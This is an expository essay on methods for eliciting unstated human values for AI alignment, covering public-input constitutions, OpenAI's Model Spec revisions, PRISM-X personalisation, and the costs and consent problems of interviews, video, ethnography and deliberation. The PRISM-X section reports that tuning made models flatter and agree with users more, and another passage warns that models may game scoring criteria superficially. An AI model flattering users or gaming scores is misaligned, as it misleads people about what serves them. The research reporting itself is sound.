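The model trained on the public's principles matched Americans' political opinions less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants may have wanted that, since people with political opinions of their own can still want an impartial assistant.

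The experiment showed that a few pages of public input can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable. It did not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution, and it left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. It also provides little evidence about tacit values, because participants wrote brief rules for a chatbot, and people can only write rules about things they have already noticed.

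### What OpenAI did with public input

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the document guides both training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to revise the Spec with public input. The researchers showed people particular cases instead of asking them for principles.

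About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests on which people might reasonably disagree. For each one, they ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer.

A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers based on its interpretation of the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time and disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI notes that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so the 80% partly reflects how that model interprets the Spec.

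The researchers tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked these against participants' explanations. In one conversation, the researcher realised that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method can handle far more responses than a person can read, but it missed this value, which was lost when software summarised the responses.

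Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some changes and postponing or rejecting others. One adopted change clarifies that the Spec allows political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, politician or party. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, gives the wording, which also appears in the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published that October. OwnYourAI also lists two proposals that OpenAI did not adopt at that stage. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to individuals, which OpenAI rejected because of the risk of large-scale targeting. Many also wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this, but postponed it until it had done more research and product work on safeguards.

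The adopted change clarified an existing rule, while the other two proposals would have loosened the limits on what the model may do. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for refusing tailored political content. Someone judging a single conversation sees a helpful letter and has no reason to think about what happens when millions of people can request them. But participants had little say once they finished ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not take the final proposals back to them, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

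### Fifteen thousand criteria

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate dataset of the criteria that participants rated and wrote. The dataset has full and shortened versions, so readers can see what the shortening removed.

The full version has around 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. For one request, about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to explain why people there accept the practice, including its Islamic context. Others wanted no religious commentary, or wanted the answer to point out men's power over women. The short version keeps at most four criteria per request, chosen because they were highly rated and compatible with one another. For the Senegal request, these are a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of gender equality, and simple analogies, which leaves out the religious context that would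 help an outsider understand the practice.

Scoring an answer against the full version is also harder on unusual ideas. Each criterion that the answer meets adds

average rating × (number of people who rated it)<sup>1/4</sup>

to the total, which the researchers then divide by the highest possible score. Participants all rated criteria that the researchers had prepared, but only the author of a new criterion rated it. With the same average rating, a prepared criterion that 16 people rated therefore counts twice as much as one that a participant thought of alone. This is sensible protection against eccentric views. But a concern that nobody else has put into words will also usually come from one person at first.

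In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. The full version predicted the crowd's order for 75% of pairs of answers and the short version for 76%, so shortening the list doesn't seem to have made the predictions worse. However, the researchers compared the scores with an average ranking, and agreement with that average would hardly change if the short list left out something that only a few people cared about. They could instead test how well each version predicts the rankings of people who disagreed with the majority.

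### Keeping the reasons

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues argue that preference labels and plain text are both the wrong formats for representing values. Preference labels have the same weakness as the record of skipped dinners, since people can make the same choice for very different reasons. Plain text can give reasons, but principles such as "be helpful" don't explain what helpfulness is or how it relates to anything else. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to be helpful could provide them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. They add that public input often produces slogans, or statements like "The AI should be fun", which are hard to apply consistently.

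One proposal is to use *thick models of value*, which set conditions on what can count as a value. The main worked example is the values cards and moral graph from Klingefjord and colleagues' trial. A developer could also require each value to be linked to a situation in which people have acted on it. If a user asks about healthy living, an assistant built this way might find out that they care about enjoying physical activity, and so not try to perfect their blood test results.

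A developer could use the winning values from a moral graph to write or select a chatbot's answers, but Edelman and colleagues say this step is not part of the method. They also describe thick models in general as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The moral graph trial therefore shows what participants thought of the graph, not how a model trained on it would behave.

The criticism of bare principles is convincing, and the public constitution illustrates it well. But the remedy may not require a special structure. A values card is itself a short text that a model still has to interpret. A few paragraphs of ordinary prose could also explain why a value matters, when another value takes priority, and who disagrees.

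Researchers could compare these options by adapting Huang and colleagues' design. They would turn the same interviews into a list of principles, a moral graph and a prose account with reasons. They would then train otherwise identical models on each and test them on situations that no interview had covered. If reasons and context help a model to generalise, the models' results should differ on these tests.

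### Do people prefer a model fitted to them?

Instead of writing values down, developers can train a model to find the pattern in people's reactions. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with the people who supplied the reactions. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries rated chatbot answers and described how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them, in 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which.

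Every version used Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, a small model, except for some of those given written profiles. The researchers tuned one copy on everybody's ratings, making the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less so. They tuned a second copy the same way, but the training also produced a short numerical code for each person, which the model receives before that person's message. A third version received a written profile of the person, containing either demographic details alone or those details plus a summary of the person's stated preferences and past ratings. The fourth version was the generic model.

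| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) | Hypothetical weekly price compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned with a code for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on everybody's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

People preferred models trained on human ratings, but fitting the model to the individual added only about 1.5 points out of 100. Most of the benefit came from training on a varied group's ratings. Outdated preferences probably don't explain the small gain from individual fitting, because 92% of participants said their descriptions from 2023 still fitted them.

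The profiles' weaker results in the last row may partly reflect answer length, so they don't establish that turning preferences into a written profile destroys what matters about them. The profiles led the model to write shorter answers, and every extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied the odds that people chose it by 1.57. Once Kirk and colleagues took length into account, the profiles no longer had a clear disadvantage in people's choices and rankings. The content of the profile may matter too. Models with the fuller summaries averaged 59 out of 100, compared with 52 for those with demographic details alone and 65 for the personally tuned model. A stronger model might also make better use of a profile.

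Besides changing how well the answers fitted, tuning made the models flatter and agree with people more, and act more like a friend. These increases were modest (0.5 and 0.6 points on scales from 1 to 10), but people rated answers with these traits higher even when length was held constant. Someone who values honesty may still enjoy being told they are right, so a preference for a model during a one-hour study is weak evidence that it serves the person's values.

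Participants in the study also rated how acceptable they found different kinds of evidence. Methods that use their explicit judgments averaged 74 out of 100, and methods that infer their preferences without asking averaged 53. Bodily responses and psychological characteristics were the least acceptable. This complicates efforts to learn tacit values from faces and heart rates, because the main attraction of these signals is that people don't have to state anything.

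### Training or testing

Some of these results support using elicited material only to test models. In a test, the nurse can read a model's advice and say what is wrong with it, as participants did in Qadri and colleagues' thick evaluation, so nobody has to reduce her action to a label as they might for training. Finding a fault can also take far fewer people than describing everyone's values. If the sample is skewed, developers may draw a wrong conclusion, but they haven't yet built the skew into every answer the model gives.

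Training also pushes a model to raise whatever score the developer chooses. Hitzig and colleagues warn that optimising for their criteria may teach models to write long, checklist-style answers that satisfy each item superficially. They see the dataset mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research, though they include controlled training experiments among its uses. The flattery in PRISM-X is an example of what optimising for a score can do. Once a model has trained on the material, a good score on it is no longer evidence that the model understands anything beyond those cases.

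One objection to using the material only as a test is that a test doesn't fix the faults it finds. If a model recommends touch too readily, the developer still has to change it, and will probably write a quick rule or use more found text, either of which would leave out the knowledge the model was missing. Keeping the material out of training is also difficult, because a developer who tries 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score has still optimised for the test, though more slowly. The constitution and the PRISM ratings show that fairly small amounts of elicited material can noticeably change a model.

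On balance, the danger is training hard on one simple score and then judging the result by the same score. Developers can avoid this by training on part of the material and testing on the rest. They should divide it by people and places, because two clips of the same nurse are too alike for one to be a fair test of training on the other. The judges should also be real people. When GPT-4o read each PRISM-X participant's conversations and answered as that person, it picked their favourite model 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time. Current models may do better, but their answers would still be guesses about values that people have not written down.

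For the nurse, this would mean training on recordings and explanations from some wards, then asking nurses on other wards to judge the model's advice. The test cases should include patients who welcome a hand on the arm and patients who stiffen. If the model now suggests moving the chair closer for patients who stiffen, it has kept some of what the nurse knew. If it recommends touch more often for everyone, it has learned the label but not when touch is appropriate.

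## What does each method cost, whom does it miss, and how should they be combined?

Filming nurses on several wards, asking them to explain what they did and paying other nurses to judge a model's advice could easily take a year. A developer who can't do all of that has to choose among these methods, and the best choice depends mainly on why a value is missing from text. In the table below, "untested" means nobody seems to have measured how well a method brings out values of that kind, so the entry rests on reasoning or individual cases.

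| | Interviews | Experience sampling | Video and bodily signals | Ethnography | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too obvious to mention | Good if someone asks, judging by picture captions | Shows how often familiar kinds of moral event occur | Viewers often agree on what to do, but text may already contain the norm | Good, through a newcomer's mistakes (untested) | Good if someone in the group disagrees (untested) |
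| Hard to put into words | Weak, and giving reasons can distort a preference | Weak (untested) | Good for correcting robots in simple tasks | Good if the researcher learns the skill (untested) | An AI mediator can suggest wording |
| Unnoticed until disturbed | Weak, because people offer plausible but false reasons | Some, in one diary study of 12 people | Possible (untested) | Good (untested) | Possible (untested) |
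| Holders write little or cannot speak freely | Possible with trust (untested) | Only people with phones (untested) | Risky, because it may record what people put up with (untested) | Good with long acquaintance (untested) | Some, in one US study of disadvantaged groups |
| Cost | Low with an AI interviewer | Low | Recording is cheap, labelling is not | High for each person studied | High for an assembly, lower for a jury |
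| Main new error | Tidy stories and borrowed words | Missed prompts, and answers limited by the question | Mistaking behaviour for values | One observer's interpretation | Conformity and respectable reasons |
| Strength of evidence | Good for predicting other self-reports, poor for behaviour | Good on frequency, thin on everything else | Moderate for norms, thin for values | Vivid cases, few comparisons | Good that opinions change, thin on why |

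Eleven of the 20 entries on reach are untested, including all four for ethnography. Anthropologists have described some of the clearest cases of unstated values, so the lack of tests isn't a reason to think fieldwork is weak. Without tests, though, nobody can say how often a year of fieldwork uncovers something that a good interviewer would have missed.

### Hours

Park and colleagues' 1,052 interviews averaged about two hours, which adds up to roughly 2,100 hours of participants' time. Hofmann and colleagues sent 15 prompts to each of 1,252 people. If every answer took two minutes, which is an assumption, answering them all would have taken about 630 hours:

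1,252 × 15 × 2 minutes = 37,560 minutes, or 626 hours

Participants actually sent 13,240 reports, which brings the total down to about 440 hours. Those reports described about 3,800 moral or immoral events, so each event took about seven minutes of participants' time. An interview takes longer but produces far more detail. Park and colleagues' transcripts averaged 6,491 words, or 6.8 million words in total. One person reading them once at 250 words a minute would need about 11 working weeks, so researchers have a strong incentive to have a language model read them instead.

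AI interviewers save researchers' time but not participants'. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe a system that completed more than 90 interviews of 45 minutes each in two days, a pace they consider infeasible with human interviewers. The participants still spent nearly 70 hours in total being interviewed.

Deliberation takes much more of each person's time. An average citizens' assembly has 85 members who meet for nine days, according to *Citizens' assemblies*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a British think tank. At six hours a day, that is about 4,600 hours, more than twice the total for Park and colleagues' interviews, which involved twelve times as many people.

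With video, most of the work comes after the recording. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) reports that 931 people recorded 3,670 hours of video and that annotators then spent more than 250,000 hours describing and labelling it, or about 68 hours for every hour recorded.

Newer collections have models write the labels instead. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,124 hours of video of people doing skilled work, recorded by 12,227 contributors with phones strapped to their heads. A model wrote a description of each episode, such as "Machine-sew and overlock sleeveless top seams", as well as more detailed instructions. The descriptions average 7.4 words and the instructions 35. These labels may be adequate for teaching a robot to sew, but probably not for recording how a nurse comforts a patient.

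### Money

The Institute for Government puts the average cost of an assembly at £758,094. A citizens' jury, in which 46 people meet for five days on average, costs £83,932. An assembly therefore costs about £990 per person per day and a jury about £365, although not every organiser reported its costs. *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?*, from the British participation charity Involve, gives a range of £150,000 to £750,000 for an assembly.

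The costs of individual assemblies vary just as widely. Climate Assembly UK's *Budget* lists £520,000 from parliament and two foundations. The assembly's 108 members met over six weekends, according to Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero*, so it cost about £4,800 per member. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use had 99 randomly selected members and met six times in 2023. It cost €1,642,056, or about €16,600 per member, according to a parliamentary answer, the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025).

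Such figures are less exact than they look. That answer puts the cost of the assembly that considered abortion at €2.05 million, while the yearly figures in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2019) add up to €2.36 million. Budgets can also leave out donated work. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* describes an assembly in Fort Collins, Colorado, with a city budget of $150,000, but private money, nonprofit help and volunteered staff time brought its total value to nearly half a million dollars.

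Much of this money pays for legitimacy, because an assembly that advises a parliament needs a credible random sample, balanced experts and publicity. Developers who only want to hear people with different lives argue about a question could probably learn a good deal from a jury, which costs about a ninth as much.

Nobody seems to publish a standard price for a year of fieldwork. The Wenner-Gren Foundation's *Dissertation Fieldwork Grant* pays doctoral students in anthropology up to $25,000, whatever the length of the project, and doesn't cover their university's overheads. That is one funder's limit, and a salaried researcher would cost several times as much.

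Team ethnography is far more expensive. In the early 2000s, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) followed and filmed 32 working families for about a week each. According to CBS News' *American Family Life In Flux*, a team of 21 researchers spent $3.6 million collecting the data, or more than $110,000 per family. The Deccan Herald puts the cost of the whole project at more than $9 million.

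Video can be very cheap to record. Dawn (2026) reports that a woman in Chennai earns just over two dollars an hour for filming her own housework. At that rate, recording as many hours as Ego4D contains would cost roughly $8,000. Paying annotators the same wage for 250,000 hours would cost more than $500,000.

This helps explain how fast the supply is growing. The startup Memories.ai says its contributors recorded over a million hours of first-person video in one month (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). Its customers want footage of hands gripping tools and stocking shelves. Some of the footage may also show how people treat one another, but no one is paying annotators to look for that.

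### The people every method misses

Most of these methods now depend on a phone or an internet connection. Even in the HubEgo collection, which covers an unusually wide range of occupations, 95.3% of the footage came from Apple devices. Grauman and colleagues acknowledge that their camera wearers mostly lived in cities or college towns.

Time is just as important. Ireland paid the expenses of its 2016–18 assembly members and contributed to their childcare, but didn't pay them for attending or for missed work, so a cleaner with weekend shifts would have lost wages by taking part. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, adds distance, disability and speaking a minority language to the reasons people stay away. Captions, translation and letting people contribute at different times could help, although Weinberg describes the early evidence as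 mixed.

Other people have a phone and a free evening but can't risk taking part. A live-in housekeeper without a residence permit, for example, may share a room, so she can't speak freely to an interviewer or answer a prompt in private. Her employers would have to agree to any camera in the house. An invitation to an assembly would probably never reach her, because organisers usually draw names from official lists or addresses. An ethnographer who got to know her over several months would have the best chance of learning what she cares about, but detailed field notes could help someone identify her.

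Participants' views can also be lost when their comments are summarised. Weinberg imagines a healthcare consultation in which many Spanish speakers raise undocumented residents' access to care, and an automated summary files their comments under "access and affordability". The organisers would have paid to reach these people, but the summary would leave out their specific concern.

Young children can't answer most questions about their values, so researchers usually ask parents. But a parent may say that bedtime stories are about learning to read, while the child cares mainly about which side of the bed the parent sits on. The child's objection when someone sits on the wrong side would be better evidence of what the child values.

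Adults with severe cognitive disabilities may also communicate mainly through gestures, sounds and refusals, which people who have known them for years often understand best. These interpreters may have their own interests. A care home, for example, might prefer to believe that a resident likes going to bed at seven. It helps to ask several people who don't share those interests, and to see how the resident reacts when given a choice. In 2014, a United Nations committee recommended that when nobody can establish what an adult wants, even after a real effort, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than their own view of the person's interests.

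No method of elicitation can reach the dead, but some left letters, wills and diaries, which gives found text a clear advantage over every other source. People who haven't been born can't be interviewed either. In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to make plans as if they were living in 2060. Exercises like this can make people think harder about the future, but they only record how present residents imagine their descendants.

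### Who can agree to a recording?

A person wearing a camera can consent for themselves, but they also record everyone they meet. The contributors in *Ego-OSCAR* (2026) filmed their own routines in places where the owner had given permission, but household members and visitors still appeared. Software then blurred faces and screens. The AI company Reka tells its paid collectors to get the agreement of any other adults present or keep them out of the frame. But a teenager or an elderly relative may find it hard to refuse when the recording helps pay the rent.

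The wearers may not feel free to refuse either. Newslaundry's *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026) quotes a tailor, Sushmitha, who knew the robot she was training might one day do her job. "Doesn't feel okay. But we are getting paid for it now," she said. Sushmitha was better informed than many people who contribute data, but her consent reflects her need for the money as well as her view of the project.

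Protecting bystanders is sensible, but it removes much of the evidence about how people treat each other. Amirian and colleagues removed children, other people's faces, all sound and any task that involved caring for another person. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026) deleted every direct interaction with someone outside the study. In Ego4D, only 612 of the 3,670 hours show faces that people had agreed to leave unblurred. Film of our nurse touching the patient's arm would be too sensitive for the HubEgo collection.

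Researchers can avoid this by recruiting everybody in a scene. At five Ego4D sites, people who had agreed to share their faces and conversations met for games and other social activities. The recordings keep the glances and tones of voice, but people who arrive for a filmed game may behave differently from friends who meet by chance.

Another option is to let people edit their own recordings. In *EgoVeil* (2026), ten people who had worn camera glasses in daily life reviewed the footage, marked what they wanted to hide and explained why. Their explanations could also be useful evidence. Someone who blurs a pile of unopened bills, or a photograph of a former husband, may reveal a concern they would not have mentioned in an interview.

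Leaving information off a form offers little protection once the video is public. Some participants in an existing video collection had withheld their demographic details. *EgoPrivacy* (2025) used crowdworkers to estimate these details from the participants' appearance, in order to study what such video reveals.

### Who owns the record of a custom?

Grauman and colleagues' guidelines generally let camera wearers withdraw at any time and delete parts of their own video. This right protects them less after publication, because nobody can recall every copy. The HubEgo licence lets anyone use the footage for any purpose, including commercial ones, although contributors agreed only to its use in training and evaluating AI and robotics systems.

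Individual consent also fits badly with values that belong to a group. One member of a community might agree to let a researcher film a ceremony that only initiated adults may see, but the ceremony is not theirs alone to share. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the *CARE principles* (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) for such cases. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and decide how others use it, and researchers should be accountable for the effects. The alliance wrote the principles partly in response to the open-data movement, which encourages researchers to make data as easy as possible to find and reuse.

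For an AI developer, this could mean asking a community's representatives before collecting anything, agreeing with them on acceptable uses, and paying for later uses as well as the first. It is also a reason to prefer retrieval to training, because material kept for retrieval can be deleted later if the community asks.

Under community control, the people who speak for a community may be the ones other members fear. If a council of older men can veto any recording, it can stop younger women from describing life under its rules. Researchers probably always need the person's own consent, and also the community's when the material is shared. Members should not need anyone else's permission to describe their own lives, although it can be hard to tell one person's story without telling other people's.

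### Using values to sell things

Anyone who wants to influence people would benefit from knowing what they care about but don't say, and market researchers already use laddering to find this out. An assistant that knew a man felt guilty about skipping family dinners could help him leave work on time, but an advertiser could use the same information to sell him expensive presents for his children.

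It is uncertain how well such targeting works. In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that matching adverts to people's personalities, inferred from their Facebook likes, produced up to 50% more purchases. Critics replied that Facebook's software helped decide who saw each advert, so the groups' purchases may have differed for other reasons. But these adverts relied on a crude guess about one personality trait. A two-hour interview about someone's life contains much better information, and a chatbot can use it in conversation and adjust when an approach fails.

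Companies change owners and policies, so a promise to use the data responsibly is not enough. It is safer to separate the material from people's names, keep it away from advertising and sales teams, and write the permitted uses into the contract with participants. Some information need not leave the home. If researchers only want to know when people sit down and get up, a device in the kitchen can record those times and delete the video.

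### What agreement between methods can show

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that researchers should measure the same thing in very different ways and see whether the results agree. Such agreement is called *convergent validity*. Two similar questionnaires may agree only because they share faults. Agreement between a questionnaire and an observer is more convincing, because fewer faults could affect both in the same way.

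Campbell and Fiske also recommended measuring at least two things at once. Suppose researchers use both interviews and home observation to study how much people value family closeness and how much they value tidiness. The invented correlations below show one good pattern and one bad one.

| What the researchers compare | If the methods measure the values | If each method mostly measures its own bias |
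|---|---|---|
| The same value by different methods | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Different values by the same method | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Different values by different methods | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the bad pattern, people who tell the interviewer they care about closeness also tend to say they care about tidiness, perhaps to make a good impression. Their answers reflect how they behave in interviews more than they reflect either value.

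Agreement is only as good as the independence of the errors. Each score can be split into three parts:

score = value + error shared by both methods + error of this method alone

If the parts are unrelated and both methods have the same total variance (a measure of how much scores differ between people), then

correlation = (variance of the value + variance of the shared error) ÷ total variance

The correlation is 0.5 if the value accounts for half of the variance and there is no shared error, but also if the value accounts for a tenth and shared error for four tenths. Measuring a second value can expose some shared errors. If a wish to look good raised every score in both methods, closeness in interviews would also correlate with tidiness in observations, and the last row of the table would rise to about 0.4. But if people feel pressure to seem close to their families and none to seem tidy,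 they might exaggerate their closeness in interviews and act it out in front of the observer, and the table would not reveal this shared error.

Park and colleagues' interviews and surveys may share errors in this way, because both are self-reports. Language models can create a similar problem across all five methods if the same model conducts the interviews, labels the video, codes the field notes and summarises the deliberation. Having people do at least one of these steps would help, probably more than using several models, because the models have learned from much the same text.

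Few studies have directly compared these methods. Graesch, Broege and colleagues (2006), in *Family Activities, Uses of Space, and Emotional Well Being*, combined observations of UCLA's 32 families with interviews, surveys and time diaries from a separate study of 500 families. Schneider and Waite (2008), in *The 500 Family Study*, describe the 500 families as middle-class, with two working parents. Graesch and colleagues wanted to know whether the two kinds of data gave a similar picture of weekday afternoons and evenings. But the two projects studied different families, so a comparison can show whether the averages match but not whether an interviewer and an observer would agree about a particular family. Campbell and Fiske's test requires using both methods on the same people.

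Many tacit values also aren't recorded as scores. Researchers can still compare two methods by using each to predict something neither has recorded, such as who will object if dinner moves to eight o'clock, and checking whether the predictions match each other and what happens.

### What to do when methods disagree

UCLA's researchers recorded each family member's location every ten minutes. According to CBS News, the whole family was in one room only 16% of the time, and in five homes this never happened while researchers were there. The anthropologist Elinor Ochs, who directed the study, concluded that people "might say they want community, but they don't seek it".

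When people's accounts of themselves differ from the recordings, they may be fooling themselves, but there are several other explanations, and each suggests a different check.

| Possible explanation | What to check |
|---|---|
| People said what sounded good | Whether they can name something they recently gave up to be together |
| Work, school and homework kept them apart | What they do on a free evening or a holiday |
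| The cameras changed their behaviour | Whether the last day looks different from the first |
| Being together doesn't require being in one room | Whether they talk between rooms, or mind when somebody goes out |
| Family members want different things | What each person says when asked alone |

CBS News reports that at least one parent had usually left home before the children woke up, which gives some support to the second explanation. It also quotes another anthropologist, Charles Darrah, who was sure that the families never forgot the cameras. There may be no conflict, since a family can want to spend time together without wanting to spend more than 16% of its time in the same room. Unless researchers say beforehand how much time together they expect from people who value it, almost any figure could seem to contradict what people say.

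Averaging the two results would make little sense, because the explanations call for different kinds of help. Families constrained by work might want shorter hours, while a family that is happy in separate rooms needs no help. Researchers can start by asking which method is more likely to be wrong about this kind of value. Interviews deserve more weight on what people noticed, and recordings on how long something lasted. If the conflict remains, researchers should report both results. An AI system could then look for actions acceptable under either interpretation, or ask the person concerned.

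### An illustration: what is a family meal worth?

The following study and its results are imaginary. Researchers want to know how much the people at the table value a shared evening meal, so that a household assistant can help plan their week. They recruit 30 families, including one with two parents, a 15-year-old called Leila, her five-year-old brother and a grandmother who lives downstairs.

| Method | What it might record | What it could get wrong |
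|---|---|---|
| Interview | Leila's mother says dinner is the only time she finds out how everyone is | She may be describing the dinners she would like to have |
| Experience sampling | Asked after 14 dinners, Leila usually reports being bored and rates the meal 2 out of 10 for importance | She may be answering quickly, or rating the food |
| Video | Leila stays at the table for about 20 minutes after she has finished eating | It doesn't show why she stays |
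| Ethnography | The grandmother eats slowly, and the five-year-old won't let anyone else take the chair beside her | The researcher knows only a few families well |
| Deliberation | Parents and teenagers from several families argue about whether anyone should have to come | Leila may defend her parents in public, or attack them |

The order of the methods matters. A fieldworker would start with three of the families, because researchers writing a questionnaire in an office would probably not think to ask who sits where. Interviews and prompts would then cover all 30 families. If four people in each family took part, hour-long interviews would take 120 hours and two-minute prompts after 14 dinners would take about 56. Filming the same dinners, at half an hour each, would produce 210 hours of video. Annotating it as thoroughly as Ego4D would take more than 14,000 hours, so the researchers would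 label only the moments where the other methods gave conflicting results. The group discussion would come last, once the researchers had found a specific disagreement to discuss.

Leila's ratings and the video seem to conflict. She rates dinner as boring and unimportant, but the video shows her staying long after she seems free to leave. She may care about the meal more than she admits or has noticed, or she may not be allowed to leave. An interview with her father supports the second explanation, because he mentions a rule that nobody gets up before the grandmother has finished.

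To find out, the parents agree to suspend the rule on ten of the next 20 evenings, chosen at random, and announce it as everyone sits down. If Leila stays on nine of the ten evenings with the rule and two of the ten without it, the rule explains most of her behaviour. If she stays on nine with it and eight without it, the rule is clearly not the main reason, though it might still have a small effect that 20 evenings are too few to detect.

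Leila might be staying out of habit or for somebody's sake. When her grandmother spends the evening with a friend, Leila leaves as soon as she has eaten. The researcher asks what would have bothered her about leaving early the night before. Leila says her grandmother would have been left with the washing-up and nobody to talk to.

Both earlier results were accurate. Dinner does bore Leila, and she stays because she doesn't want her grandmother to sit alone. If Leila asks the assistant to fit a drama class into her week, it should look first at the evenings when her grandmother is out.
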